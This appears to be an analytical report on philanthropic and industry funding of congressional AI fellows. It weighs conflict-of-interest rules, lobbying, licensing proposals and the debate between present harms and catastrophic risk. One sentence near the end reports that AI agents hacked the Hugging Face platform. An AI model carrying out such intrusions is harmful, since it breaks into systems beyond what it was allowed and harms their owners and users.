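Calling Open Philanthropy "the AI industry" is an exaggeration. Its main donor owned part of one AI company, but Open Philanthropy funded many groups with no such connection. Levine said that some of its grantees working on AI policy did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophic risk.

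But Stretton also has a broader argument that does not depend on profit. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, written testimony to a House committee on modernising Congress, he warned against funding fellows "with the intent of pushing a particular policy perspective". Levine's denial of a financial motive does not address this. Zwetsloot came closer to addressing it when he told Bordelon that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that its fellows disagreed about the dangers of AI. However, he was describing Horizon's intentions, and its main donor could have had different ones.

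Stretton also responded to the objection that an office would have little use for an expert who can't work on the subject she knows best. He said that fellowships exist to educate the fellows, and that Congress should spend more on its own staff instead of using fellows as free labour. His answer is consistent with the Senate's rule, but it would not have helped an office that needed someone who understood AI in 2023.

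David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He told Bordelon that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobbying group using an apparently independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

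Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), also pay for congressional fellows. This shows that the practice is common but does not answer Skaggs's criticism. A better reply is that Open Philanthropy had publicly listed the first class of fellows, which suggests it was not trying to hide the arrangement.

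Skaggs nevertheless identified a gap in public disclosure. A senator who names Horizon as the source of a fellow's pay has reported the payer correctly, but the form would not mention Open Philanthropy. The ethics manual requires every source of funds to be identified when an office considers conflicts of interest, yet the public may see only the organisation that pays the fellow directly.

### How well the Senate's reports work

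Stretton's organisation, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), has examined these forms twice. Its first review covered 2,014 Senate forms dating back to 1988. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* reported that about 27 percent did not name the source of the fellow's pay and about 24 percent did not give the amount. POGO later put these figures at 16 and 17 percent, perhaps because it then counted only supervisors' reports, not fellows' agreements to follow the code of conduct.

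POGO's second review covered 630 more forms, most of them from 2016 to 2018, according to its *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Of the 442 reports on outside pay among them, about 14 percent lacked the source and about 14 percent lacked the amount.

Missing forms were a bigger problem than incomplete ones. POGO compared the Senate's records with lists of former fellows that two sponsoring organisations had published:

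| Organisation | Senate placements | At least one required form on file | Both forms on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, 2008–2018 | 230 | 42% | 30% |
| American Political Science Association, 2010–2018 | 89 | 37% | 26% |

Compliance was improving, at least at AAAS, where half of the 26 Senate fellows in 2017–18 had filed both forms. Even complete forms were hard to use because people had to visit a Senate office to read them. POGO could not run the same check on the House because the House kept no records of its fellows.

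The reviews also found apparent conflicts. In 2016, for example, a fellow funded with $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society worked on a major energy bill. The society endorsed the bill after the Senate added a nuclear amendment. POGO did not accuse the society of deliberately using its fellow to change the bill, and nobody outside the office knew which sections the fellow had worked on.

These figures show that the Senate was enforcing its rules poorly only a few years before Horizon's fellows arrived, so the absence of a reported violation in 2023 is weak evidence that everyone complied. Because the figures all predate Horizon, they are not evidence that its fellows or their supervisors failed to file.

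POGO has also placed fellows in Congress. At the time of its second review it had two on House committees, one working for a Republican and one for a Democrat. It published each fellow's stipend and host office, and its fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. It also limited its conversations with them to matters like pay and administration. Stretton says these rules put no undue burden on the organisation or its fellows. But POGO's programme was small and ran only from 2018 to 2019, and a funder with interests across all of AI policy would find it harder to keep its fellows from working on issues that affect those interests.

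### Fellows with money from AI companies

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), published seven weeks after Bordelon's first article, described a case with much more direct industry involvement. That October, AAAS had placed six AI fellows with the Senate Banking Committee and five senators' offices, including those of Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 percent of the program's funding.

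Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the programme to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July. Mundie then asked friends at the companies for money. He said he had acted on his own initiative, and AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked.

Horizon contributed $150,000 to the same programme. Zwetsloot described the money as "leftover general funds" and said Congress urgently needed people who understood AI. The gift meant that donors' money could pass through Horizon and then AAAS before it reached a fellow, and the Senate's form might name only AAAS.

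The companies had a far more obvious financial interest in AI law than Open Philanthropy did, yet the AAAS programme may fit one version of the Senate rule more easily, because five companies paying about a third of the cost are not a "primary" source, even if they count as a single industry. Under the committee's broader wording, which has no such threshold, the fellows should have avoided issues related to the companies' interests, and that would have ruled out most of an AI fellow's work.

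Stretton objected to this programme as well, and compared it to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. TechCongress, by contrast, had stopped accepting corporate donations by 2023 and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford, though it began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Its founder, Moore, told Bordelon he saw it as a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI.

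## Did the fellows change AI policy, and in whose favour?

Bordelon wrote that Horizon's congressional fellows seemed to be directly involved in drafting AI legislation. He cited Open Philanthropy's description of the job, which included "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". He also cited photographs from the closed AI Insight Forum of September 2023 that showed at least two Horizon fellows, one from Rounds's office and one from Heinrich's.

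This is weak evidence that fellows were writing bills. A job description lists what a fellow might do, and the photographs show only that two of the senators leading the forum had AI staff with them. That meeting was also one of nine the senators had held by December, with 165 guests in total, according to Fortune (2023).

The host offices' replies are more informative, although each office had a reason to play down outside help.

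| Host office | Reply to Bordelon |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan; the senator makes his own decisions |
| Heinrich | The senator decides policy, and the fellow always works under senior aides |
| Rounds | No reply |
| Young | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and mostly supports Young's work on a biotechnology commission |
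| House Science Committee | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities, which include innovation and competitiveness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and now has a permanent job there |

The two committees described real policy work. The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on chipmaking and research, has several provisions on AI research. But neither committee mentioned catastrophic risk.

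Blumenthal's refusal to answer is the most suggestive response, because his fellow had come from OpenAI and Blumenthal was proposing licences for companies like OpenAI. But the timing makes it less likely that the fellow played a large role in the framework Blumenthal and Hawley published on 8 September. Nobody in Horizon's first class went to Blumenthal's office, so his fellow probably arrived with the second. Horizon announced in an August 2023 post, reproduced by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that this class was starting work that summer. The fellow may have had only weeks to influence the framework, though there was more time to help with the detailed bill that Blumenthal hoped would follow.

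Later evidence comes from Horizon's own profiles of its fellows, which the Washington Examiner used in its 2025 report. One fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls, studied whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. Fellows clearly do substantive work, which is why offices want them. But neither Bordelon nor the Examiner identified a decision that would have gone differently without them, which would be needed to show that they changed policy.

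### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attended the same September forum. She told Bordelon that the network's concerns were "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers who focused on human extinction would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and would adopt policies that did not fit existing problems.

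Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, explained how this might happen. He said that Congress has little time for technology, and that people who work on AI policy sense that "we get one shot" before Congress moves on. If Congress is going to pass only one major AI law, spending time on extinction leaves less for discrimination.

Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for RAND, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. A think tank can do both because it can hire another researcher, but his reply doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian's argument about lawmakers' limited time.

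Horizon's defence is that its fellows disagree with one another. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation. This makes it hard to treat the fellows as a bloc, although Raji had described the wider network as "so homogenous in their ideology". But even a sceptic who spends a year writing memos about catastrophic risk keeps the subject in front of a senator.

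The best experimental test so far, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), studied the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses this result, notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The result may not apply to policymakers, because a committee chair has to choose the subject of the next hearing, whereas a survey respondent can worry about both risks at once.

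Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including two about journalism and election deepfakes. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six and found that they sidelined present harms, which she attributes mainly to the technology industry. Its witnesses promised enormous benefits, described AI as inevitable and tied it to American values, and senators repeated these ideas. When Blumenthal brought up a pause in AI development, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach interpreted the testimony and did not measure how much time each subject received. Still, her account suggests that promises about AI may have drawn attention away from current harms more than warnings of catastrophe did.

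Lawmakers were divided. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico follow-up from around the end of 2023, quoted Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as saying that very few of the people lobbying him asked for rules on biased facial recognition, which supports the critics. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Hosting a fellow was a poor guide to what a senator thought. Senators Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan were both alarmed about AI's potential for mass destruction, though neither was on Bordelon's list of host offices. Rounds, who was on it, said that the thought of AI-assisted biological war kept him up at night, yet he did not want to slow American companies significantly.

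Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Politico that attention to catastrophic risk did not mean "a dismissal of all other research". He pointed out that people had called his organisation's pandemic work speculative before Covid. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank economist, also said that Washington should address both kinds of risk. But he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction", which is the attitude that Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared.

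### A licensing plan from RAND

The most direct evidence of lobbying in Bordelon's article concerns Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who was not a Horizon fellow. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar. The plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, and Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties."

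Alstott told the recipients that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished. He also said Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND, the first of which came the same month, had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

The email shows that someone in the wider network was quietly promoting licensing in Congress five months before Blumenthal and Hawley proposed it. Bordelon did not identify the 40 staffers, so it is unclear whether any of them worked for those two senators or were Horizon fellows. Blumenthal could also have heard about licensing without a fellow, because RAND's president, Matheny, publicly recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, and OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to adopt it.

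RAND also has the best-documented influence on policy. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* credited it with a crucial role in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action, according to the Examiner. As RAND's president, Matheny had reason to emphasise success to his staff, but these two accounts are still much stronger evidence than a photograph of a fellow at a meeting.

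### Would licensing have protected the leading companies?

Raji predicted that only "a subset of companies" could cope with a licensing regime, and that it would entrench existing monopolies. The argument depends on the fixed costs of a licence, which requires audits, lawyers and risk managers. These take up a much larger share of a small company's budget than of OpenAI's.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes another way that rules can favour large companies. Regulators who know little about a technology turn to experts for advice, and many AI experts work for the dominant companies. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

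Levine replied that the costs would fall on rich companies and spare start-ups. That holds for a rule that covers only the most powerful models. But according to AGORA, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework covered general-purpose models like GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses, so a small company with a high-risk product could also have needed a licence. Even a rule limited to the most powerful models would apply to a start-up once it had a model that could compete with those of the leading companies.

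Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners." Moskovitz held shares in Anthropic, so Clark's position counts against the idea that licensing was a scheme to enrich Open Philanthropy's donors. But his reason for opposing it supports Raji's prediction about competition. Altman supported licensing, so leaders of the two companies with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy disagreed about its network's best-known proposal.

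People can also favour concentration without hoping to profit from it. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that many in the movement think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". Raji may therefore have been right about what licensing would do, even if Levine was right that money was not the motive.

Congress did not adopt licensing, so nobody found out whom it would have favoured. AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal in September 2024. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025. Most ordered studies, supported AI projects or brought people together to discuss them, and very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems. By early 2026 Congress had still not regulated AI "in any meaningful way", according to *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis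 and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen.

More recent bills take a different approach. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make leading developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and the Kill Switch Act would make them keep the ability to shut down their models (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Lawmakers now have reasons to worry about AI that did not come from the fellows. A month after Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the reporting bill, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of representatives urged House leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, 2026, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Two months later a technology industry coalition asked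 the next Congress to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

### How the story spread

Other outlets quickly picked up Bordelon's article and often made its claims stronger. TYT (2023), a left-leaning online news show, presented it that same day as a story about Silicon Valley billionaires. In Fortune, Lazzaro described the fellowships as an attempt by "Silicon Valley forces" to sway officials "quietly from the inside", and discussed them alongside the nearly $69 million that five of the largest technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. This framing, like Stretton's remark about the AI industry, blurred the difference between a donor with AI investments and the industry itself.

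Conservative outlets emphasised other parts of the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed" and pointed to its founders' donations to Democrats. It also wrote that the fellows were working to shift policy towards existential risk, whereas Bordelon had attributed that purpose to the network around them. The New American accused Open Philanthropy of using a tactic from "the authoritarian playbook" and misreported a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, as $5.2 billion. Fortune, The New American and the Examiner all repeated Bordelon's mistaken claim that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers fellows in Congress. Their agreement adds little to the evidence because they relied on his article and apparently did not check the law.

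Some effective altruists who discussed the article online thought Bordelon had let critics dismiss the movement's ideas without looking at its extensive writing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Others thought the concern about conflicts of interest was reasonable, given the investments, board seats and marriage that tied Open Philanthropy to AI companies. One commenter blamed the movement for writing in jargon aimed at people it had already persuaded.

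In 2023 critics feared that Moskovitz's money was protecting the leading AI companies, but in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, complained that such money was turning the public against the industry. He argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured and cited research that traced much of the funding for strict regulation to Moskovitz and a few other donors, Fortune (2025) reported.

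### The opposing lobby

In May 2024, Bordelon himself reported that IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign to convince Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch supported the campaign. Key lawmakers had begun to soften their warnings about AI. Lieu, who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know the specific threat before legislating. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path". Young, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, said people grew more comfortable with the government's existing measures as they learned about the models.

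This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network had taken over Washington. Open Philanthropy's grantees had arrived early, when few others were paying for AI policy staff, and they lost influence within months once large companies organised against them. Some effective altruists complained that Bordelon treated corporate lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister, though his second article did at least report on the companies' money.

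### Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

By 2025 attention had moved from licensing to chips. Many effective altruists support restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as do national security hawks. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was in his office, Banks had also written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about Nvidia's dealings with China.

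Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The connection is plausible, but Banks and Warren would have been suspicious of China without a Horizon fellow. The bill would restrict Nvidia's choice of customers and help American buyers of its chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic. That gives critics another reason to ask whose interests the network serves, although Altman has argued that American companies are not short of high-end chips.

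The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This makes a partisan scheme unlikely, despite the donors' record of giving to Democrats. It is weaker evidence against an ideological aim, because a funder that wanted both parties to take catastrophic risk seriously would also want fellows in both.

### The scale of company money

Horizon is still growing. Its network now has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University, and its fellows joined those of TechCongress at a Capitol Hill event in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026). Horizon's fellows may also have disproportionate influence, because no House member appears to employ a staffer who works only on AI, though Irwin reported in October that Moran was about to hire one.

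But companies now spend far more on AI policy than Horizon does. According to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025. That is about 25 times what Horizon spent in 2024. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, and found that corporate clients accounted for 82 percent of the activity. The comparison is rough, because fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

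Companies are also spending on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Those focused on AI had put $43.3 million into congressional races by June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz are the main funders of Leading the Future, which opposes rules it thinks would stifle innovation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. In 2023 Raji expected OpenAI and Anthropic to benefit from the same licensing law, but by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding opposing campaigns over how strictly to regulate AI.
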